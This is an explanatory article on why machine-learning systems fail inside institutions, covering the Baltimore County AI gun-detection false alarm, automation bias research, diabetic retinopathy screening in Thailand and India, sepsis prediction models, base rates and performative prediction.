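# Why AI systems fail inside institutions: algorithms, bureaucracies and the people who operate them

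## What makes an AI system brittle inside an institution?

Armies, hospitals, courts, police forces and benefits agencies now use machine-learning systems to flag, score, rank or recommend. These systems derive their behaviour from example data instead of rules written by a programmer. Some do well in tests but fail once people start to act on their output. Engineers call a system *brittle* when its performance drops sharply under conditions that differ from those they built and tested it for, and they usually mean the model alone. In an *institution*, an organisation with rules, records, roles and incentives, the word also has to cover the people and procedures around the model. A wrong output does no harm if somebody catches it in time, but harm can also follow after somebody has caught it, as happened at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025.

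### A false alarm at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends for a lift home after football practice. He had a bag of crisps. Software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, searches the school's security camera footage for objects resembling firearms. The district introduced the software in 2023 and had it running in every school by the spring of 2024.

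The *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) described how staff handle alerts. Safety staff in the central office review each alert and notify the police if they validate it. If they cancel it, nobody does anything further. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness". This kind of arrangement, in which a person must approve an output before it takes effect, is called a *human in the loop*.

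The software raised its alert at 7:04 p.m. Omnilert's staff saw the image first and, according to the company's statement in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, thought it closely resembled a gun and passed it on within seconds. By 7:06 three people had cancelled the alert: the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager, and the police department's Safe Schools Facilitator. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer who works with the school. He called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Police with guns drawn detained all four boys. They searched one of the boys, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, but the students say police searched all four.

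The principal apparently called because she had not noticed that the alert was cancelled. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, investigated, and the local news outlet The Banner published a detailed account of the findings. The alert went to five people in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it as a text message, followed the link to the video and zoomed in on the picture. The cancellation came as another text, and investigators found that zooming in on a phone screen could lead a user to overlook it. The principal told them that she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff and spoken to police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

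The four students sued in November 2026, and their lawyer's account differs from the Inspector General's. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, he argues that the principal *overrode* the cancellation, meaning that she decided against it, and he asks whether she had the authority. The complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, adds that she sent the resource officer a screenshot more than ten minutes after the cancellation notice went out. No court has tested either account. The remedy depends on which is right. If she knew about the cancellation, the fault lies in a procedure that let one person restart what the designated reviewers had stopped; if she did not, it lies in the messages. The Inspector General's account relies on the principal's own recollection, though the finding about the phone screen gives it some independent support.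 Neither account explains the police response. Omnilert says everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation, which would include ten people in the department that sent the cars.

### Model, institution, operator

The model did make a mistake, though its cause is disputed. The company blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the Inspector General attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Mistakes of this kind were routine. The district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the students' lawsuit treats this as a false-positive rate above 99%. That is a slightly stronger claim, because a camera that picks up an officer's holstered pistol has detected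 a real gun that needs no response. Either way, so few alerts required a call mainly because of the low *base rate*, the share of cases in which the condition sought is present. Almost nobody in front of a school camera is holding a gun, so even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms.

The district had placed reviewers behind the model to catch those errors, and on 20 October they did so in about two minutes. The superintendent could therefore say that "the program did what it was supposed to do", and Omnilert that its system "operated as designed". Both statements are defensible about the software, but they leave out the *operators* (the people who use its output to decide or act) and the rules that connect them. At Kenwood, the cancellation did not reach, or did not bind, the person who was about to make the phone call. A second link failed after that. WMAR-2 News' *State officials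 say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* summarises investigators' finding that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

Separating the parties also clarifies the argument about race. Allen is Black, and his family believes the software flagged him for that reason. The Inspector General found no evidence of bias, reasoning that the program does not consider race and detects only moving objects. But a detector that does not consider race can still raise more false alarms about one group than another, and only comparing alert rates between groups would show whether this one does. Allen's grandfather has also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. That question is about an operator, so an audit of the software could not answer it.

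The same product, Omnilert, had failed in a different way nine months earlier at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a student shot another student dead in the cafeteria and then killed himself. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that Omnilert was active, but the pistol never came into view of a camera running the detection software. The camera coverage fell short, and the buyers may have expected too much of the system. The article also reports that there is little to no empirical evidence of such systems preventing a shooting in a real school.

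Baltimore County retrained its administrators and police partners in November 2025. Within weeks of the Kenwood incident, another alert brought police to Parkville High School. They searched a building and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The district still uses the software in all its schools.

### The vocabulary of reliance

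Omnilert's detector is *decision support*, meaning that it scores, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. The best-known hazard of such systems is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over information that contradicts it. Psychologists have reproduced it many times in experiments. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In a *commission error* the operator follows wrong advice, like a driver who steers past a "road closed" sign because the satnav points that way. In an *omission error* the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it, like someone who sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spellchecker did not underline it.

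Kenwood looks like a commission error, since the principal acted on a wrong alert. It is harder to say whether it was automation bias. By her account, she tried to check but had not seen the message that contradicted the alert. The outcome alone rarely shows what an operator was thinking, and this difficulty comes up in nearly every case where investigators blame over-trust.

*Over-reliance* means following a system more than its accuracy warrants, and *under-reliance* means following it less than its accuracy warrants. Both definitions assume that someone knows the accuracy, but in many institutions nobody does. *Nominal review* is human approval that the rules require but that rarely changes an outcome. The Kenwood reviewers were clearly doing more than this. A *workaround* is an unofficial practice that staff use to get their work done despite a system or a rule, such as clerks sharing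 one login all day because the computer keeps signing them out. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use, as when a detector trained on bright, sharp pictures has to work from grainy footage at dusk.

### Ironies, misuse and abuse

Research on these problems predates machine learning. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who worked on industrial process control, described the central difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate because they regard the operator as slow and unreliable, yet they leave that operator to do whatever they could not automate, watch the machine, and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which, after about half an hour, even motivated people could no longer effectively monitor a display on which little happens. Operators also struggle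 to take over, because their skills fade without practice and abnormal conditions demand more skill than routine running. Better automation gives them less practice, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, is a standard example of brittleness. Kahn and colleagues recount that ice on parts of the aircraft produced inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew then stalled the plane while many warnings made the situation hard to understand. The crash raised a concern that protective automation had eroded pilots' ability to fly without it.

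Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer decides faster than a person can, or weighs more variables, the person cannot check the decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The same limit applies to people who approve AI output. A reviewer shown a photograph of a supposed gun can judge the result quite well by looking at the object, but one given a risk score for a benefits claimant may have nothing comparable to look at.

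In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined four terms for how people handle automation. *Use* is an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, and *disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped. They traced much disuse to false alarms, and many false alarms to designers who had set the alarm's threshold without regard to the base rate. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers, whom the operator may never meet, automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of those left working with it. Abuse tends to lead operators to misuse and disuse. The Kenwood findings give some grounds for applying the term "abuse" there. The district said administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but it produced no attendance logs, and investigators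 learned of only a few meetings on the alerts and no individual instruction.

### Can an organisation prevent such accidents?

Sociologists have argued since the 1980s over what makes systems brittle. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Charles Perrow held that systems with two properties will have serious accidents however well people run them. *Interactive complexity* means that small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that staff cannot understand at the time. *Tight coupling* means that one step follows another so fast, with so little slack, that nobody can interrupt the sequence. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because, though perhaps rare, they are inherent in the design. Extra safeguards may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact.

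A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin observed that aircraft carriers and air traffic control had few accidents, even though they looked hazardous on any such scale. They called these *high-reliability organisations* and attributed their safety to constant training, close attention to small failures, overlapping checks, and a habit of letting whoever knows most at that moment decide, whatever their rank. Hospitals have since borrowed heavily from this work.

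Each side has a fair criticism of the other. Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute a long safe run to luck and treat any accident as confirmation. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, and with budgets and a single-minded focus on safety that a school district or welfare office lacks. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found more near-accidents than the Berkeley group would have expected. Nancy Leveson and colleagues objected in 2009 that both camps confuse reliability with safety, since every component can meet its specification while the system as a whole does something dangerous.

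Leveson's objection fits Kenwood best, while Perrow's theory fits about half of the case. Copying fifteen people into each alert was a safeguard, but it added a path to the police that bypassed the reviewers, much as Perrow would have predicted. But the coupling was loose, since eleven minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's call. That was ample time to sort things out by phone, and events sped up only once the precinct had the report. The Inspector General's recommendations fit both traditions: review how many people receive alerts, have staff view all alerts in one app, and train school executives and police together twice a year.

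### Where the causes lie

Kahn and colleagues offer a more practical scheme, which sorts the causes of automation bias by where somebody could intervene.

| Level | What it covers | Their case | At Kenwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Knowledge, experience, trust in oneself and in the system | Tesla drivers who took Autopilot for more than it was | A principal who reported an alert meant only for her awareness |
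| Technical design | Interface, feedback, overall design | Airbus and Boeing cockpits | A cancellation that was easy to miss behind an enlarged image |
| Organisation | Training, procedures, stated priorities | The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air-defence systems | Fifteen recipients, thin training, no effective check before the police set out |

The scheme helps correct the habit of looking no further than the person closest to a failure. But it doesn't show how much each level contributed, and the levels overlap. The principal's grasp of the protocol, for example, depended on her training. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, workload and stress can reduce or worsen the bias, but they leave these factors out of their study, which is a large omission for emergency work.

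Several of the most instructive cases involve no machine learning. Kahn and colleagues include the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran its local branches. Those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the software was wrong. The Patriot missile system and some of the best-documented failures in welfare administration also ran on rules written by people.

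Such cases still show what matters in how an institution handles a learned model's output: who has to prove the computer wrong, who has the authority to stop an action, and whether a correction reaches everywhere the error did. None of this depends on how the software reached its answer. The cases are much less useful for diagnosing and repairing the error itself. When a written rule is wrong, an engineer can in principle find it, show that it fails the same way each time, and rewrite it. A learned model has no such rule to correct. It gets some proportion of cases wrong, and that proportion can rise when the world changes, even if nobody has touched the code. Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alarms but misses more real guns. An institution that adopts a learned model should therefore expect regular errors for as long as it uses the model, and it needs a way to cancel them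 that works even after the office has closed.

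## Why does a model that tested well do worse in use?

Developers usually test a model on cases already collected and labelled, and the score measures its performance on those cases. A hospital that buys the model may treat different patients, see the target disease less often, or care about something the labels did not capture. Its staff will also act on the output, which changes the data the model receives next. Any of these differences can make a good test result misleading, and not all of them are faults in the model.

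### Distribution shift in the Thai eye clinics

During training, a model learns whatever patterns separate positive examples from negative ones. If the cases in use look different, those patterns may be fainter or missing, yet most models still return an answer without flagging the case as unfamiliar. The cause can be as mundane as a change in how staff take pictures, in a machine's calibration or in the mix of patients, all of which Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) mention in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*.

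A developer can prevent some wrong answers by making a model reject poor input. Google Health did this with a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can blind people with diabetes. Google had trained the system on high-quality photographs and set it to reject any below a quality threshold. But someone then has to deal with the patients whose photographs the system rejects.

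When Google tried its eye-screening system in Thailand, the country had about 4.5 million diabetic patients and 200 retinal specialists. Without it, nurses sent photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist, whose reply could take ten weeks. The system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. They found that the model needed better pictures than under-resourced clinics could reliably produce. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

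Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not easily leave work. Nurses thought some of these trips were unnecessary because they saw no sign of disease in the images, and they lost time retaking or editing them. The system also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had poor internet connections. One nurse said her clinic could screen only ten people in the first two hours, though patients had been waiting since six in the morning. The system also helped in some ways. Beede (2020) reports in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that nurses could identify a positive case at once and refer the patient sooner. Her team also changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed an ungradable image alongside the patient's records before sending the patient to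 another clinic.

Despite these problems, the model may still have read eyes accurately. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. Its *sensitivity*, the share of people with sight-threatening disease whom it flagged, was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked each image. Its *specificity*, the share of people without sight-threatening disease whom it did not flag, was 95.4%, compared with 95.5% for the specialists.

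The largest documented deployment since then is in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where the system has screened more than 600,000 people. The plans for Thailand are still mostly targets. *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (Wang, 2025) announced a plan for about a million free screenings there over ten years. Google has licensed the model to three companies that aim for six million screenings across India and Thailand. The companies still needed local approval when Google announced this.

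Brant and colleagues drew a random sample of 4,537 of the Indian patients and compared the system's results in live use with its earlier results. The figures for sight-threatening disease are the easiest to compare.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand, retrospective, first screening round | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Thailand, retrospective, second screening round | 90.1% | 97.9% |
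| Thailand, live (Raumviboonsuk and colleagues) | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| India, live (Brant and colleagues) | 95.9% | 94.9% |

Sensitivity does not clearly fall in live use. Specificity is two to three percentage points lower, which means false alarms for about 5% of the people without the disease instead of 2%. The studies used different patients and cameras, so the move to live use may not explain the gap.

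Images that the system could not read affected far more patients. It rejected 20.9% of the Indian images as ungradable, while the ophthalmologists who graded the same sample rejected 13.1%. On a rough split, about 13 of the 21 percentage points come from the patient's eyes or how the picture was taken, and no model could have recovered them. Patients over 60 had ungradable images about twice as often as younger ones, possibly because of clouding in the eye or pupils that did not open fully. The other eight points come from the model's quality threshold, which its developers deliberately set cautiously and could relax. The accuracy figures deserve some caution because they exclude ungradable images and any on which the three graders could not agree, which were probably the hard cases. Another reason for caution is that Google employees co-wrote the study.

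### The same model with a lower base rate

A model can do worse in use, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, when the condition is rarer than it was in the test set. Developers often have good reason to test on a set with many positive cases, because a random sample might contain too few to measure performance. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for detecting sepsis, counts this balancing of datasets among the choices that strongly influence reported performance.

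A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% might be run on 10,000 patients in a test set, where 20% have the condition, and on 10,000 patients on a ward, where 2% do.

| | Test set (20% ill) | Ward (2% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 2,000 | 200 |
| True alerts | 1,600 | 160 |
| Missed cases | 400 | 40 |
| Patients without the condition | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| False alerts | 800 | 980 |
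| All alerts | 2,400 | 1,140 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 14% |

The model behaves identically in both columns. It flags four in five of the ill patients and one in ten of the others, but on the ward the others are so numerous that their 980 false alerts swamp the 160 true ones. In general, if *p* is the base rate, the share of alerts that are right is

(sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

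Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. In this example it rises from 88% to about 90%, and a model that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate on the ward. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes how accuracy can be misleading in the same way in the diagnosis of myeloma, a blood cancer. The plasma cells on which the diagnosis depends may make up only 1% to 15% of the cells in a bone-marrow sample, so a model can score well by recognising the other cells.

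The Indian eye data contain a real example. Severe retinopathy affected 3.7% of the patients with readable images, and 50.7% of the system's flags for it were right. Sight-threatening disease, a broader category, affected 10.1%, and 67.9% of the flags for it were right, even though the system's sensitivity and specificity were both slightly lower. It is tolerable for half the flags to be wrong when a false alert leads to an eye examination and a missed case may lead to somebody losing their sight. It is much less tolerable when a false alert brings armed police, as it did in Baltimore County.

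An institution can do this calculation before it buys a system, if it knows its own base rate and can trust the developer's figures for sensitivity and specificity. American hospitals learned from their sepsis alerts how much these figures depend on what the developer chose to count as a case.

### A label that stands in for the disease

A model learns to reproduce the labels in its training data. Often the institution has no record of what it cares about, so the developer uses something on file instead, called a *proxy label*. Even an expert's diagnosis is partly a proxy. Gitau points out that experienced haematologists classify borderline plasma cells differently, and that a majority vote among them removes that disagreement from the labels. A model that scores 94% against such labels matches the professional consensus 94% of the time, which doesn't mean it is right about the patient 94%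 of the time.

The gap was much wider for a model that predicts sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to find patients whose sepsis nobody has yet recognised. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

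According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic labelled sepsis cases using billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Antibiotics were also among its inputs, so flagging a patient whom a doctor had already begun to treat could count as a correct prediction.

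Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at Michigan's own hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They reviewed 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, during which the model had scored the patient every 15 minutes. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria closer to those federal agencies use, and they discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Their main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

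Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model missed 1,709 of them, a sensitivity of only 33%. It still raised alerts for 6,971 patients, 18% of the total, enough to make staff start ignoring them. About 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis. Of the roughly 840 cases the model caught, only 183 involved patients who had not received antibiotics in good time, the group an alert could have helped most.

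Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, attributed the fall to 0.63 to how Epic had defined sepsis and its onset, and said that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. The model had done fairly well at a task that was of little use to a hospital. Differences between hospitals also mattered. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

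### The second Epic model

Those results describe the original version of the model. Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a different type of model, trained on each hospital's own records and on an international clinical definition called Sepsis-3. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

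Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new version through 227,091 encounters at four American health systems after it went live. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests. By that measure, performance did not generally drop, and the new version did better than the original at every site. The original's AUC, which the team calculated in the background, ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. All four sites used the same definition of sepsis, so the definition cannot explain that spread. The remaining explanations are differences in the patients and in how each hospital works.

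Hospitals still faced many false alerts. When the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. The model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it better at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where 4% of patients without sepsis had false alerts, than at Oregon Health & Science University, where 12% did. Yet only 20% of MetroHealth's alerts were correct, compared with 26% of Oregon's, because sepsis was less than a third as common among MetroHealth's patients. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed far more cases or raised far more alerts than it expected.

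Part of the loss came from the workflow, and the AUC leaves that part out. During a patient's first hour, the model is unreliable without a blood count, so Epic recommends disregarding its scores until the result arrives. The wait depends on who draws the blood and how busy the laboratory is. The researchers therefore excluded patients who became septic within the first hour and had no result, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan, it gives a usable warning in about 42% of all cases there. Of the other 58%, roughly half had no usable score in time and the model missed the rest. A faster laboratory might give some of the first group a usable score in time, though a patient who arrives already septic may look ill enough that staff need no alert.

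### When predictions change the data

The Epic studies also have a problem that no choice of test set can remove, because hospitals predict sepsis to prevent or treat it. If staff act on an alert and the patient recovers before meeting the criteria for sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Staff treat all 100 early, and 40 of the 60 never become septic. The hospital's data show only 20 correct alerts, although the model was right about 60 patients. If engineers retrain the model on those data, it will give similar patients fairly low risk scores and stop flagging them. Staff then stop treating them early, more of them develop sepsis, and the next retraining raises their scores again. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) calls such repeated updating a cat-and-mouse game.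 It gives the example of a disease forecast that later looks wrong because it prompted public health measures that slowed the disease.

Other predictions help cause the outcomes they predict. A bank that considers somebody a bad risk may charge them a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) put both patterns into one mathematical framework. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution of data and looks for the model with the smallest average error on it. In performative prediction the distribution depends on the model. Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once an institution has deployed it. If ℓ(*z*; θ) is the model's error on a case *z*, its *performative risk* is

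PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it has the smallest average error on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data gives engineers no reason to change it.

A stable model no longer needs retraining to keep up with the changes it causes, and an institution could easily mistake this for proof that the model works. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that stability means only that the data the model has induced cannot refute it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a mathematical example in which the search for a stable model ends at the one with the highest performative risk. Even the model with the lowest performative risk is not what a hospital wants, because this measure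 rewards accurate predictions whether or not the patients do well. A sepsis alert that prevented every case it predicted would look useless by this measure. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) therefore separates the goal of predicting accurately from that of steering events towards a particular outcome.

Wong and colleagues had to deal with self-confirming feedback in their 2026 study. In their version of the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if clinicians order a body-fluid culture and give antibiotics within a set period. An alert may prompt clinicians to do both, which makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert more likely to count as correct. They acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. As reassurance, they point out that the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably when the new version of the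 model arrived, and that all four sites had already been using alerts from the old one.

The reassurances cover only the change from one version to the other. If the old alerts were already prompting extra orders, the historical rate would include those orders, and a comparison with it could not reveal the effect. The comparison between the two versions was also slightly uneven, because only the new version's alerts reached clinicians and could influence the labels. Running both versions silently for a while would have avoided both problems. The paper describes this as the ideal design, but it wasn't possible because the hospitals had come to depend on the alerts for patient care.

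## Why do operators accept wrong output?

Some operators accept a wrong output because they never notice the error. Others judge correctly at first but change their minds when they see that the system's output differs. Psychologists have three main explanations: checking takes effort, attention drifts away from a task that a machine seems to be handling, and people treat the machine as an authority. All three can be true of the same person, but the remedies differ. Paying operators for accuracy might help those who are saving effort, but it would do little for those who believe the computer's judgement is better than their own.

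### Effort, attention and authority

People tend to think only as hard as a task seems to require, and a recommendation on a screen gives them an answer with almost no thought. Accepting it is often reasonable, since an operator who redid all of the system's work would gain nothing from having it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can and manual correction makes a crash more likely. But an operator can seldom tell from a single output whether they are deferring sensibly or relying on the system too much.

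Raja Parasuraman, who helped define misuse and disuse in 1997, later put more weight on attention. He and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they argued that both complacency and automation bias come from how people allocate limited attention. Operators with several duties attend to whatever seems to need it most, and a task handled by a reliable system seems to need it least.

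In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran a flight simulation in which participants had to steer and manage fuel while an automated system watched for malfunctions. Participants often failed to notice when the system missed a malfunction, but they did very well when watching for malfunctions was their only task.

People may defer to computers as authorities, an idea closely associated with Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s. They may regard a computer as more objective and consistent than a colleague. An employer who buys a system and tells staff to use it probably strengthens that impression.

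Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known early experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students carried out simulated flight tasks. Some had only gauges, which were always right, and others also had an automated aid that prompted them when an event needed a response but was sometimes wrong. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

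The missed events fit the attention account well. The wrong actions are harder to explain that way, because the prompt had drawn the students' attention to the event and the correct reading was in front of them. They seem more likely to have been saving effort or to have believed the aid. But they were students with nothing at stake, so the experiment doesn't show whether professionals would do the same.

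### Experts and trained users

Experience makes operators less likely to accept wrong output, but it doesn't fully protect them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and some of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

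In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

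*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received error-free recommendations for six patients with physicians who received flawed ones for three of the six. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% on average in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three patients with flawed recommendations, it was about 28 points on those.

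However, the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may reflect help that the second group never received rather than harm from being misled. All the physicians had also taken the course, so the trial shows that the course did not fully protect them from being misled, but not whether it helped.

### Three times in four

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School report three experiments in which 1,372 people, some without an AI assistant, tried to solve puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

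Participants with access could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o for most puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation each time. Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did and the chatbot was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

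The 73.2% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people are tempted to give anyway, and participants without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The change in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
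| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

These percentages include puzzles on which participants had a chatbot but never opened it. In the first experiment, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 points overall. If it had no effect on the puzzles where participants left the chat closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it.

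The third experiment is relevant to the effort account. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. Some of the deference was therefore avoidable. The rewards may have made people try harder, or the feedback may have taught them how often the chatbot was wrong. The experiment can't separate these effects because it introduced rewards and feedback together.

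But the rewarded group also did much better without the chatbot. Compared with how each group did alone, a wrong chatbot lowered the rewarded group's performance by about 19 points and the other group's by about 12. The comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, but it gives no sign that effort removed the damage.

Belief in the system's authority also seems to matter, since participants who said they trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. In the first experiment, about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, yet people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it. An operator who feels sure of an answer may therefore have done little to check it.

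Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from automation bias because they think people stop deliberating altogether. They recorded which answers people adopted, but this is weaker evidence about whether people deliberated. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same in the data as someone who copied the answer.

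### What time pressure does

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people more likely to accept wrong output. In the second Wharton experiment, participants who had 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 74.6% for those with unlimited time. But the deadline did make people less likely to reject the chatbot's mistake and solve the puzzle themselves. In the pooled data, the share of cases in which they did so fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%.

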